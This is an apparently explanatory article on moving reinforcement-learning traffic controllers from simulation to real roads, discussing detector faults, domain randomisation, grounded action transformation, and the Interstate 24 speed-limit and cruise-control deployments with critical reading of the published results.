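Small errors in the simulated arrival rate matter most when a junction is near capacity. Suppose each green light can release 10 cars. If 9 cars arrive per cycle in the simulator, the queue always clears. If 11 arrive on the street, the queue grows by one car per cycle, or 60 cars an hour with a one-minute cycle. A policy trained without lasting queues has had no chance to learn how to manage them.

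Many simulations also fix every vehicle's route in advance, but real drivers change routes in response to the signals. If a learned policy speeds up the main road, drivers on parallel streets may switch to it, and the extra traffic can cancel out the time saved. A policy trained with fixed routes can't learn to account for this.

### How simulated drivers follow each other

A car-following rule determines how each vehicle speeds up or brakes behind the one in front. A common one is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. It gives a car's acceleration as

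dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and s the gap to the car in front. The rule compares this gap with the desired gap s\*, which has three parts: a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in the driver's preferred time gap T, and an extra distance that depends on Δv, the speed at which the car is closing in on the one in front. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable rate of braking. The exponent δ, usually about 4, sets how sharply acceleration falls off as the car nears v₀.

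For example, let v₀ = 15 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and δ = 4. One car is 20 metres behind another, and both are travelling at 10 m/s. The desired gap is 17 metres, and the car behind accelerates slightly, at 0.12 m/s². If the car in front is travelling at only 5 m/s, the desired gap rises to 31.4 metres and the car behind brakes at 2.5 m/s².

These constants affect how many cars get through a green light. If drivers pull away 2.5 seconds apart instead of two, a 20-second green releases eight cars instead of ten. If nine cars arrive per cycle, the queue then grows, even though the demand estimate was correct.

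The formula's drivers are also never distracted by a phone. SUMO, the open-source simulator, uses a different rule by default, in which drivers go as fast as the limit allows while keeping enough distance to stop. It varies acceleration randomly to represent imperfect driving. But SUMO's traffic is designed to be collision-free, as Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sim2Signal*, a set of tests for simulation-trained signals. Conflicts at junctions end in emergency stops, so a policy trained in SUMO never experiences the crashes its decisions might cause.

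Drivers who ignore signs cause a similar problem for learned speed limits. Suppose a sign lowers the limit from 70 to 50 mph. If every simulated driver obeys, the average speed falls to 50. If only one real driver in four obeys, it falls to 65, ignoring any drivers stuck behind slower cars. Researchers measured this kind of mismatch on Interstate 24 (discussed in the next section).

### What detectors miss

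Real detectors fail often. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest missed 29 per cent of their measurements on average. A failed detector may report zero, which looks the same as an empty lane, so a signal that acts on that reading can leave a full lane waiting. Müller and Sabatelli modelled a junction in Lemgo, Germany, where a camera failed to register a car on a rainy night. Video systems also typically detect cars only up to about 60 metres from the stop line, and most detector loops cover 35 metres or less.

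To measure the effect of such faults, Al Rafi and colleagues trained signals in CityFlow, a fast simulator, and tested them in SUMO, which stood in for the street. They first adjusted the two simulators until a policy performed about equally well in both, then introduced faults only in SUMO. The table gives average travel times in seconds at three single junctions. "Noise" is the standard deviation of a random error added to the signal's observations.

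| Junction and fault | Learned signal | Max-pressure | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, noise of 3 | 369 | 144 | 183 |
| Bullhead City, noise of 5 | 1,107 | 130 | 183 |
| Bullhead City, range of 100 metres | 2,333 | 123 | 183 |
| Tempe, noise of 5 | 163 | 160 | 198 |
| Tempe, range of 20 metres | 665 | 149 | 198 |
| Cologne, noise of 5 | 56 | 68 | 114 |

Without faults, the learned signals averaged 127 seconds in Bullhead City, 151 in Tempe and 55 in Cologne. The noise made almost no difference in Cologne, but in Bullhead City a modest error made the learned signal far slower than a plan that uses no detectors. Only 419 cars got through in the hour, compared with about 1,370 under the best remedy. A short detection range may do so much harm because the signal's counts stay low even when the road is full, and in training low counts meant light traffic. Each figure comes from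 one trained policy, so another training run might fail elsewhere.

A signal may also detect only some vehicles by design. *Partially Detected Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Leteurtre and colleagues, 2019) simulated a junction that receives data only from cars with a radio or a phone app. Detected cars waited less than the others, although the difference shrank in heavy traffic. The signal then kept learning for three simulated years while the share of detected cars rose from 10 to 100 per cent. Waiting times generally fell. But when the signal was trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, some updates caused severe delays, mostly early on when it detected few cars. Signals trained with PPO and two related methods stayed stable.

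### False reports from vehicles

If a signal relies on messages from vehicles, somebody can send it false ones. Drivers have a motive to do this, because detected cars wait less. In the earlier max-pressure example, the east–west phase had a pressure of 8 and the north–south phase had 2. Seven fake northbound cars would raise the north–south pressure to 9. The north–south road would then get the green even though the roads ahead of it were nearly full, and the nine cars on the east–west road would have to wait.

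A learned signal has no such simple formula, so it is harder to predict which false reports would change its decision. The noise tests give a rough idea of how much delay false reports could cause. In Bullhead City, an error with a standard deviation of 3 nearly tripled the average travel time, from 127 to 369 seconds. Those errors were random, but an attacker could choose the lane and the moment, so might cause as much delay with fewer false reports. Training on random errors would not necessarily protect a signal against deliberate ones.

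### Signals that can't do what the policy asks

In a simulator, a signal can usually change to any phase immediately, but some real signals display a countdown that must end before a new phase begins. Al Rafi and colleagues tested delays of 20 to 60 seconds with a decision every ten seconds, so two to six earlier decisions were still waiting to take effect. These delays caused a larger median increase in travel time than any other kind of fault they tested.

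Losses caused by the delay before a decision takes effect were among the easiest to correct. In one method, a model uses the current traffic and the pending decisions to predict the queues at the moment a new decision will take effect, and the policy chooses a phase for those queues. This removed most of the loss, even though the method always assumed a 20-second delay. Training the policy under the delay without this prediction helped far less.

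Real controllers also block some phase changes. In tests with rules from American signal plans, the strictest version allowed only one next phase, and three others blocked about 43 per cent of changes. If the policy chose a forbidden phase, the controller kept the current one. A simple remedy was to use the policy's highest-ranked permitted phase instead. Combining this with training under varied rules recovered the most lost performance.

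### Domain randomisation

Engineers can make a simulator more accurate, but they can't find the correct value of every setting. In domain randomisation, they train the policy in many versions of the simulator, hoping it will handle the real street as one more variation. The Tartu researchers did this by varying how vehicles responded to steering. Müller and Sabatelli applied the method to the Lemgo junction in SUMO.

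1. They chose a range for each uncertain setting. For example, traffic volume varied from 85 to 118 per cent of the estimate, drivers' speeds from 0.6 to 1.4 times the limit, and the chance of missing a vehicle from 0 to 6 per cent.
2. At the start of each simulated hour, the program drew a new value for every setting.
3. The policy ran the signal for that hour, and PPO updated its weights.
4. After 10,000 simulated hours, the researchers tested the policy elsewhere without further training.

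Formally, the program looks for the policy

π\* = arg max E_μ[ E_τ[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] ]

where μ is one set of simulator settings and τ is one run with those settings. The inner average is the ordinary objective for a single simulator, and the outer one covers all the versions.

The test used a Vissim model of the same junction, drawn from satellite images. The simulation had a different car-following rule and three sets of sensor errors whose exact values the researchers had kept out of training.

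| Training method | Average queue (metres) | Longest vehicle wait, averaged over lanes (seconds) | Pedestrian wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 13.7 | 206.2 | 3.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 10.0 | 136.6 | 3.4 |
| Meta-learning | 9.4 | 98.3 | 4.9 |
| Meta-learning, then adjustment in Vissim | 9.5 | 101.0 | 4.7 |

Randomisation shortened queues by about 27 per cent and vehicle waits by 34 per cent. Meta-learning, the alternative, trains starting weights that can be adapted to a new simulator in a few updates. The program starts from weights θ and makes a trial update for each simulator i, θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the loss in that simulator and α is the step size. It then changes θ to reduce the total loss after those updates. Meta-learning helped vehicles more than randomisation did but made pedestrians wait about 40 per cent longer. Five extra episodes of learning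 in Vissim did not improve the average result, perhaps because faulty sensors also distorted the reward. The comparison did not include a conventional controller.

Müller and Sabatelli go too far when they argue that a policy that transfers well from SUMO to Vissim will very probably transfer well to a street. Their test used the same types of sensor error as the training, and kept traffic volume at the estimated level. The training ranges were also narrow. Simulated cars accelerated at 2.5 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Al Rafi and colleagues use 0.5 m/s² for snow, more than nine standard deviations below that average.

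Randomising over wider ranges can also worsen performance, because the policy is trained for conditions it may never meet. In Al Rafi and colleagues' tests with a noise of 3, randomised training cut the average travel time in Bullhead City from 369 to 149 seconds. But on a 16-signal network in Hangzhou, it raised the average from 479 to 775 seconds.

### Grounded action transformation

Another approach uses data from the place where the signal will operate, called the target. Grounded action transformation, which comes from robotics, changes the actions in the simulator so that their results resemble those in the target. It needs two models. The forward model f learns from target data to predict the next traffic state ŝ from the current state s and an action a. The inverse model h learns from simulator data which action leads from one given state to another. Together they replace the policy's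 action with a grounded action:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) and âₜ = h(sₜ, ŝₜ₊₁)

*Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (Da, Mei and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for altering the simulator of a single junction. The aim is to reduce the total difference between the altered simulator's next-state probabilities and those of the target, P\*(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

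1. Train a policy in the ordinary simulator.
2. Run it in both the simulator and the target, and record the states and actions.
3. Fit the forward model to the target records by reducing its squared prediction error, and fit the inverse model to the simulator records.
4. Continue training in the simulator. Whenever the policy chooses an action, compute the grounded action and carry that out instead.
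5. Update the policy from the results, then collect new data and repeat.

Suppose the policy gives a green light to a north–south queue in snow. The forward model predicts that the queue will hardly shrink, because cars start slowly. The same green would clear the queue in the simulator, so the inverse model substitutes an action that leaves it almost unchanged. The policy then learns that the green achieves less than it seemed. However, the signal has only eight phases, and possibly none reproduces slow traffic accurately. A phase that holds the north–south queue may release cars on another road that would not have moved on the real street.

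The two models can also be wrong, especially about situations missing from their data. Da and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty u of each grounded action and keep the policy's original action if u is at or above a threshold α. The program resets this threshold after each round to the average uncertainty it has just recorded:

α = Σ u / (T × E)

where T is the number of steps in an episode and E the number of episodes in the round.

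Da and colleagues trained in CityFlow, where trips averaged 111 seconds, and SUMO again represented the real world. The table gives the average travel times, in seconds, in SUMO.

| Conditions in SUMO | No remedy | Uncertainty-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly loaded lorries | 158.9 | 144.7 |
| Heavily loaded lorries | 177.3 | 164.7 |
| Rain | 205.9 | 183.2 |
| Snow | 332.5 | 284.3 |

The method recovered between about a fifth and a third of the lost time. In the first row, the loss fell from 47.7 to 33.5 seconds. Without the uncertainty check, it fell only to 44.9 seconds, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. The threshold also had to be chosen carefully, because fixed values of 0.2 and 0.8 both gave worse results than no remedy.

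### Several signals at once

With more than one signal, the next state at a junction also depends on its neighbours. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, compare three ways to handle this. A single pair of models can cover the whole network, but it becomes hard to train as the network grows. Each signal can have its own pair, but these models then ignore the neighbours. In the joint-local version, each signal has its own pair, which also receives the observations and actions of signals within a set distance:

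ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = fᵢ(oᴸᵢ,ₜ, aᴸᵢ,ₜ) and âᵢ,ₜ = hᵢ(oᴸᵢ,ₜ, aᴸᵢ,ₜ, ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

The superscript L marks the combined information from signal i and its neighbours. The forward model predicts only signal i's own next observation, because the neighbours' observations also depend on signals further away.

The calculation that grounds signal A's action assumes that signal B will carry out the action its policy chose. If the program changes B's action at the same moment, A's grounded action no longer has the intended result, and the error can spread from junction to junction. One solution is to change the actions of neighbouring signals in turn. On a road with three signals, the program changes the actions of the outer two in one round and the middle one in the next. Another solution is to change each action with a small probability, such as one divided by the number of signals. In a 16-signal network, the program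 then changes one action per step on average, though neighbours can still occasionally change together.

Turnau and colleagues also trained in CityFlow and tested in SUMO. The average travel times, in seconds, were as follows.

| Method | Rain, 3 signals | Rain, 16 signals | Snow, 3 signals | Snow, 16 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 309.9 | 485.6 | 473.3 | 593.1 |
| One pair of models for all signals | 297.6 | 485.6 | 472.7 | 593.1 |
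| Separate pairs | 276.9 | 476.7 | 463.4 | 573.1 |
| Joint-local, taking turns | 265.6 | 468.8 | 459.3 | 567.8 |
| Joint-local, random choice | 263.0 | 467.1 | 456.1 | 566.2 |

In CityFlow, trips had averaged 121 seconds with three signals and 327 with 16. The best version therefore recovered a quarter of the loss for three signals in rain, but only 5 per cent in snow. Adding the uncertainty check shortened trips by another two or three seconds on the three-signal road, which is within the variation between runs.

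The comparison also favours the remedies, because the researchers reported each remedy's results from the training round that did best in SUMO, but chose the policy without a remedy by its results in CityFlow. A city could not try hundreds of versions of a policy on its streets and keep the best.

### When the "real world" is another simulator

All these tests of remedies used a second simulator in place of the real world. This lets researchers repeat a test exactly and change one thing at a time, but the tests cover only the differences they thought to include. Al Rafi and colleagues gave both simulators the same road layout and demand, so drivers could not respond to the new signals by changing their routes or staying at home. The researchers also left out pedestrians and tested each kind of error separately, except for some combined sensor faults.

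Even under these conditions, the remedies were unreliable. Al Rafi and colleagues compared 18 methods on ten networks, and only the methods for handling delayed or forbidden phase changes worked consistently. For changes in how vehicles move, the basic form of grounded action transformation recovered almost none of the lost performance, while the uncertainty-aware and joint-local versions did about as well as domain randomisation. Some of these researchers had also developed the two newer versions, so they had no obvious reason to understate how well those versions worked. When detectors failed, even the best method often led to longer travel times than using no remedy.

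Grounding also needs data that are harder to collect on a street. In the benchmark, it used 100 simulated hours of data from the target environment. Collecting that much on a street at two peak hours a day would mean running an unproven policy for 50 days. Da and colleagues suggest using existing records instead, but those mostly contain the current controller's decisions. The forward model would therefore have few examples of the new policy's unusual choices. For those choices, the uncertainty check would often keep the original action, leaving the simulator's error uncorrected.

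## Speed limits and cruise control on Interstate 24

Two controllers trained in simulation have run on Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville, Tennessee. Since 8 March 2024, a learned policy has chosen the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of the highway. A shorter test in November 2022 used 100 cars with experimental cruise control in ordinary traffic. Researchers trained the speed limit policy with many agents at once, and the learned cruise control with only one.

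The road has eight to ten lanes and carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. In the morning rush hour, traffic repeatedly stops and starts, and a driver can come upon a queue moving 50 mph slower. Variable speed limits are meant to prevent rear-end crashes by slowing drivers before they reach the queue. Tennessee's transport department switched on its signs in June 2023. At first the signs followed a hand-written rule called speed matching, which posts a limit close to the slowest speed measured nearby and raises it by 10 mph at each sign further back.

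### What each sign observes and is rewarded for

Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed the learned replacement and described it in three papers. In the first, Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, treat each sign as an agent and give all the signs one shared policy. Every sign observes five numbers:

- the average traffic speed near the sign
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor
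- the speed near the next sign upstream, which drivers reach earlier
- the occupancy near that upstream sign
- the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream, further along the road

The policy chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The program chooses the limits in order, starting with the last sign drivers reach and working back up the road, so information about a queue passes from sign to sign through the fifth number. The signs change only after the program has chosen all the limits.

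The reward for sign i is

r = 0.2 r₁ + 0.3 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

where aᵢ is the sign's limit, aᵢ₋₁ is the limit at the next sign downstream, and v is the measured traffic speed, capped at 70 mph.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| r₁, adaptability | −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign does not show 30; otherwise 0 |
| r₂, safety | Positive if the limit is one step above the next sign's, or 70 when that sign shows 60 or 70; −2(aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)/10 if it is more than 10 mph above; 0 if the next sign shows 30 and this one shows 30 or 40 |
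| r₃, mobility | (e^(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1), which rises from 0 in stationary traffic to 1 at 70 mph |

Suppose traffic at a sign is moving at 28 mph and the next sign shows 30. The mobility part adds 0.14 to the reward whatever the sign shows, at least until drivers react. Posting 70 subtracts 2 for adaptability and 2.4 for safety, so the reward is about −4.3. Posting 40 gives −1.9, and posting 30 gives 0.14.

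The safety part of the reward favors a gradual reduction in the limits, on the assumption that drivers will then brake gradually. No part of the reward counts crashes. The mobility part depends on how fast traffic moves, so a sign can affect it only if some drivers respond to the limit.

### Training on seven simulated miles

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in TransModeler, a commercial traffic simulator, on a seven-mile model of the westbound road. The policy in training controlled eight signs, and seven others always showed 70. For the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the main road while others merged from a busy ramp, and a queue formed. The researchers then halved the flow on the main road so the queue could clear. They assumed only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, although a slow car also holds back the drivers behind it.

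The training method was PPO with a central evaluator, and one run took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer. This is self-play in the broad sense, since the agents share one policy and have no opponent.

The researchers then installed the policy on 34 simulated signs over 17 miles and ran each test ten times. In the first test, a version trained without the central evaluator failed to post a 30 mph limit in congestion 55 times per run, compared with 19 times for the version trained with it.

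The paper's summary claims a 58.6 per cent improvement in mobility over speed matching, which corresponds to the queue results from the test in which half the drivers obeyed. With 5 per cent obeying, as in training, the longest queue was only 14 per cent shorter than under speed matching, and 29 per cent longer than with no variable limits. Queues were shortest without variable limits in every test. Zhang and colleagues expected this because a queue in their simulation doesn't reduce the number of cars the road can carry, so slowing drivers down doesn't improve traffic flow. The case for the signs therefore rests on safety. With 5 per cent obeying, the learned policy reduced the simulated variation in speed along the road by 58 per cent, and speed matching did about equally well.

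### The action mask and the safety guards

American rules allow a reduction of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. The reward penalises larger drops but can't rule them out. In the simulated test where every driver obeyed, the policy broke the rule about twice per run. After training, the researchers therefore added an action mask, which removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. For each sign, it removes every limit more than 10 mph above the one on the next sign drivers will reach. If that next sign shows 30, only 30 and 40 remain. The Atlanta traffic signals described earlier already had a similar mask during training.

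Three safety guards then check the policy's choice. The first, also called speed matching, keeps the limit close to the speed of traffic. If the policy chooses 30, the guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of ten and posts that instead, as long as it does not exceed aᵢ₋₁ + 10. If the policy chooses 70 when the sensor shows heavy traffic, the guard also posts the rounded speed. It leaves choices of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged.

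The table shows an invented example with five signs near the end of a queue. The sign after the fifth shows 30.

| Sign, in the order drivers reach it | Traffic speed (mph) | Choices left by the mask | Policy's choice | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 63 | 30 to 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 52 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 33 | 30 or 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 24 | 30 or 40 | 30 | 30 |

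The program starts at sign 5, where the policy's choice of 30 matches the traffic. At sign 4 the policy chooses 30 again, but the guard rounds 33 up to 40 and posts that instead. The mask at sign 3 uses this corrected value to allow up to 50, and the limits rise from there. The signs are half a mile apart, so a driver sees the first reduced limit a mile and a half before the sign that shows 30.

At sign 4, the training also conflicts with the rules applied on the road. At 33 mph, the reward penalises any limit other than 30, while the guard always changes 30 to 40. If the guard had kept the 30, the mask would have held sign 3 to 40, sign 2 to 50 and sign 1 to 60, and the warning would have started half a mile earlier. The traffic authority requires the guard so that it can explain the limits easily to drivers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement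 Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, acknowledge that this prevents more unusual strategies for breaking up waves of stopped traffic.

The second guard caps the displayed limit at the legal maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph on parts of the road, even if the policy chooses 70. The third removes a "bounce", a single sign with a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. Drivers who pass limits of 30, 60 and 50 would speed up for half a mile and then have to slow down again. In the 2024 paper, the guard replaces the middle limit with the lower of its neighbours, giving 30, 30 and 50. In the team's 2025 paper, it uses the higher neighbour, giving 30, 50 and 50.

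### From the simulator to the road

Before letting the policy control any signs, the researchers fed it live data from the road and checked which speed limits it would have posted. On 8 January 2024 it responded sensibly to a crash, although its training had included no crashes. It took over the signs on 8 March and has since used data from 60 radar units to choose a new limit for each sign every 30 seconds, day and night.

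Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the simulator differed from the road. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours, then compared every pair of samples by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other. The real days varied more than the simulated runs, which closely resembled one another. The distance between simulation and reality was larger than the distances within either group. The sensors also reported every 30 seconds rather than the 60 seconds the researchers had assumed in training.

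These distances show that the policy was working with unfamiliar observations, but they don't explain why. Drivers may have obeyed the signs more or less often than the assumed 5 per cent, or the traffic itself may have been different. The 2023 paper had left measuring drivers' response to future work.

The 2024 paper cites the policy's high share of final decisions as evidence that the policy handled the mismatch. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) updates this share using 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table gives the percentage of decisions that no safety guard changed.

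| Signs and times included | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, all day | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| All signs, rush hour | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4 | 97.6 |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, rush hour | 93.0 | 86.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 98 per cent excludes signs with lower maximum limits. This is partly reasonable, because the policy was trained without those limits and selects 70 mph whenever the road is clear. Changing 70 to 55 at such a sign corrects a known gap in the training rather than a misjudgement of traffic.

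The all-day figures also make the policy look better because traffic flows freely for much of the day, and choosing 70 on a clear road is easy. In the eastbound rush hour, the guards changed more than one decision in eight even at signs with the normal maximum, mostly to match the limit to the traffic. The figures also don't show the mask's effect, because a decision counts as the policy's own even if the mask had removed the limit the policy would otherwise have chosen. The share measures how often the policy's choices satisfied the rules, but a limit that satisfies every rule can still appear too late to warn drivers.

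### Testing the warnings with cameras

To check the warnings, the researchers used I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 high-definition cameras along 4.2 miles of the road. Its software tracks individual vehicles, and the team used their paths to calculate the speed in each lane every four seconds and every 0.02 miles. They then computed how cars entering at 15-second intervals would have moved through this traffic and which speed limits their drivers would have seen. The test covered seven westbound signs on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024.

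If a car slowed below 30 mph between two signs, the sign it had just passed should have shown 30. A warning was false if the sign showed 30 but the car never slowed to 40 mph or less. The old rule ran on the same data without controlling the signs.

| Controller and its data | Slowdowns correctly warned of | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule, radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy, radar | 88.6% | 1.6% |
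| Learned policy, cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy, cameras, separate limit for each lane | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The learned policy missed 11.4 per cent of slowdowns, compared with 25.6 per cent for the old rule, without giving more false warnings. The gain is 14 percentage points, though the paper calls it 14 per cent. Because the comparison used the same mornings for both controllers, it is the best evidence that the new policy itself improved something.

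The comparison has two limits. Drivers on those mornings were reacting to the learned policy's signs, so the old rule was tested on traffic it had not influenced. The definition of a correct warning also favors the learned policy, because its reward trained it to show 30 in slow traffic. A sign showing 40 to a driver who then slowed to 28 counts as a miss, although it gave some warning.

The measuring instrument affects the result nearly as much as the controller does. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated the learned policy with the same radar data it used to set the limits, it appeared to warn of 98 per cent of slowdowns. The cameras recorded many brief slowdowns that were lost in the radar's averages. Feeding camera data to the policy also cut its misses by almost half without further training.

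The policy also responds quickly to unexpected queues. The researchers labelled 546 such queues from January to June 2024 by hand, mostly from plots of traffic speed. On average, the learned policy lowered a limit less than a minute after a queue began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old rule. For the 337 queues that also appeared in the traffic control centre's records, staff took more than nine minutes on average to log the event. Some staff now treat an unexpected change in the signs as a hint to check the cameras for a crash.

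### What happened to crashes

In the 2025 paper, the researchers claim that the system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent. They compared the year before the signs started on 20 June 2023 with the year after. They called a sign active when it showed a speed limit below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran the radar data through the control program to see whether a sign at each crash would have been active.

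| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper doesn't show how it arrived at 26 per cent, but 14 and 12 add up to it. The reasoning would be that crashes rose by 12 per cent where the signs could not help, so without the signs they would have risen elsewhere too. Even then, dividing one change by the other gives a reduction of about 24 per cent. The total number of crashes hardly changed, but traffic grew by 6.6 per cent over the same period, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5 per cent.

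The comparison also depends on sorting crashes the same way in both years. The "active" label was calculated for the first year but came from the signs' own records for the second. If the calculation marked signs as active slightly too often, it could have put about three crashes a month in the wrong row, enough to produce both the fall and the rise. The fall in the active row, from about 221 crashes to 190, could also be due to chance. If crashes happen independently, a change at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

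Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell by half, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The signs could explain it, since a quick warning protects drivers approaching a crash. But the same road project includes new signal timings for diverted traffic and signs that close blocked lanes, which may also have helped. The researchers say crashes would probably have increased without the signs, as they did on other roads nearby, but they give no figures for those roads.

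None of these changes can be credited to the learned policy in particular. The old rule controlled the signs for the first 262 days of the second year, and the learned policy for the last 104. Zhang and colleagues combined the two periods to get a larger sample and to avoid seasonal effects. Their result therefore concerns the introduction of variable speed limits, which has reduced crashes elsewhere without any learning. The 2024 paper cites a Belgian study that found 18 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Testing the learned policy's effect would require alternating it with the old rule, perhaps week by week, for long enough to record several hundred crashes under each.

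In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that the learned system was still controlling the road and that a longer evaluation of crashes was under way. They called the existing crash figures preliminary and expected them to change. They also published the control program with data from one morning rush hour, so other researchers can reproduce its decisions.

### The 100-car test of November 2022

The cruise control test aimed instead to reduce stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, when one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and after enough cars someone has to stop. The stop then travels backwards as a wave, and every car that meets it burns fuel slowing down and speeding up again. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb some of the braking and pass on a smaller disturbance. In an earlier experiment with about 20 cars on a circular track, a single car controlled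 by a hand-written rule cut everyone's fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent.

CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and other partners, tried to achieve this in ordinary traffic. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the research began in 2014 and culminated in the test on Interstate 24. The project developed several kinds of controllers, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned ones.

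The researchers trained the controller using speeds they recorded from an instrumented car on Interstate 24. They did not build a full simulation of the motorway because it would have been slow to run and hard to adjust to real traffic.

1. A simulated lead car repeats one of the recorded drives, including its stops and starts.
2. The learning car follows it.
3. Behind the learner come 24 cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula given earlier, with settings that make small disturbances grow.
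4. PPO updates the policy according to how much fuel the cars use and how the learner drives.

The final controller adjusts the car's built-in cruise control. It sets the maximum speed and one of three following distances, of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. This gives it less control than choosing the acceleration directly, but the car keeps its standard safety functions. Using the built-in cruise control also allowed the project to equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few. A central server suggests a target speed based on traffic data about three minutes old. The cars do not communicate with one another.

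The reward at each step is

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − (c₃/n) Σ Eᵢ − c₄P

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v_target the server's suggestion. Eᵢ is the fuel that car i is using, averaged over the learner and the cars behind it. P is 1 if the gap to the car in front becomes too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weights.

The researchers took several attempts to reach this formula. Their first reward consisted only of penalties for the learner's own fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties. The second version added 1 for every step and penalised bad gaps, but the cars still crashed, and even when the learner saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The crashes stopped with the third version, which counted the fuel used by all the following cars and looked further ahead. That controller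 kept as large a gap as it could, so the fourth version also penalised large gaps.

### Results of the cruise control test

The deployed system combines two policies, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for higher speeds, because the low-speed policy drove far too slowly on a clear road. Jang and colleagues tested the combination in simulation with one controlled car in every 25. Where the table gives a range, the result depended on which version of the speed-planning program the server used.

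| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon, uncontrolled | Miles per gallon, controlled | Average speed, uncontrolled (mph) | Average speed, controlled (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0–49.2 | 40.1 | 39.2–39.3 |
| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 | 71.9 | 72.1–72.2 |

In the stop-and-go wave, cars travelled 21 to 30 per cent further on a gallon and lost about 2 per cent of their speed. Fuel economy improved by only 3 per cent in the bottleneck and not at all on a clear road. The fuel savings therefore depend heavily on how often real traffic forms waves like the simulated ones. The tests used only two recorded drives, and a formula controlled the 24 following cars, with settings the researchers had chosen to produce waves.

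Jang and colleagues present the 2022 test as the first in which policies learned in a traffic simulation could dampen large waves on a real motorway. The test shows that such a policy can run in ordinary cars among ordinary drivers. The fuel figures in the table are much harder to confirm on a real road, because traffic varies from one morning to the next and nobody can repeat a morning without the controlled cars. Other drivers can also change lanes into the gaps that those cars leave, and the share of controlled cars depends on how many of the 100 are on the same stretch at once. Before the main test, the team drove four controlled cars on the road and replayed their recorded movements in the simulator, but the fuel savings of the cars behind them were still simulated.

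The deployed cruise control did not come from self-play, even in the broad sense, because only one car learned during training. Copies of the policy interacted only later, in tests and on the road. Some of the same researchers had earlier used multi-agent training in a simulation of Interstate 210 in California. Average fuel use there fell by 25 per cent in traffic with artificial waves when a tenth of the cars were controlled. The researchers had considered Interstate 210 for an earlier, ten-car test before choosing Interstate 24.

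## Learned signals at real junctions

There is less public documentation of learned junction signals than of the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24. Cities and companies have announced many "AI" traffic lights, but the label covers forecasting programs, schedulers and advice to engineers as well as policies learned in simulation. The best-documented learned policy at street junctions comes from VivaCity, a British company that makes camera sensors for traffic. The policy learned as a single agent, without self-play.

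### VivaCity in Greater Manchester

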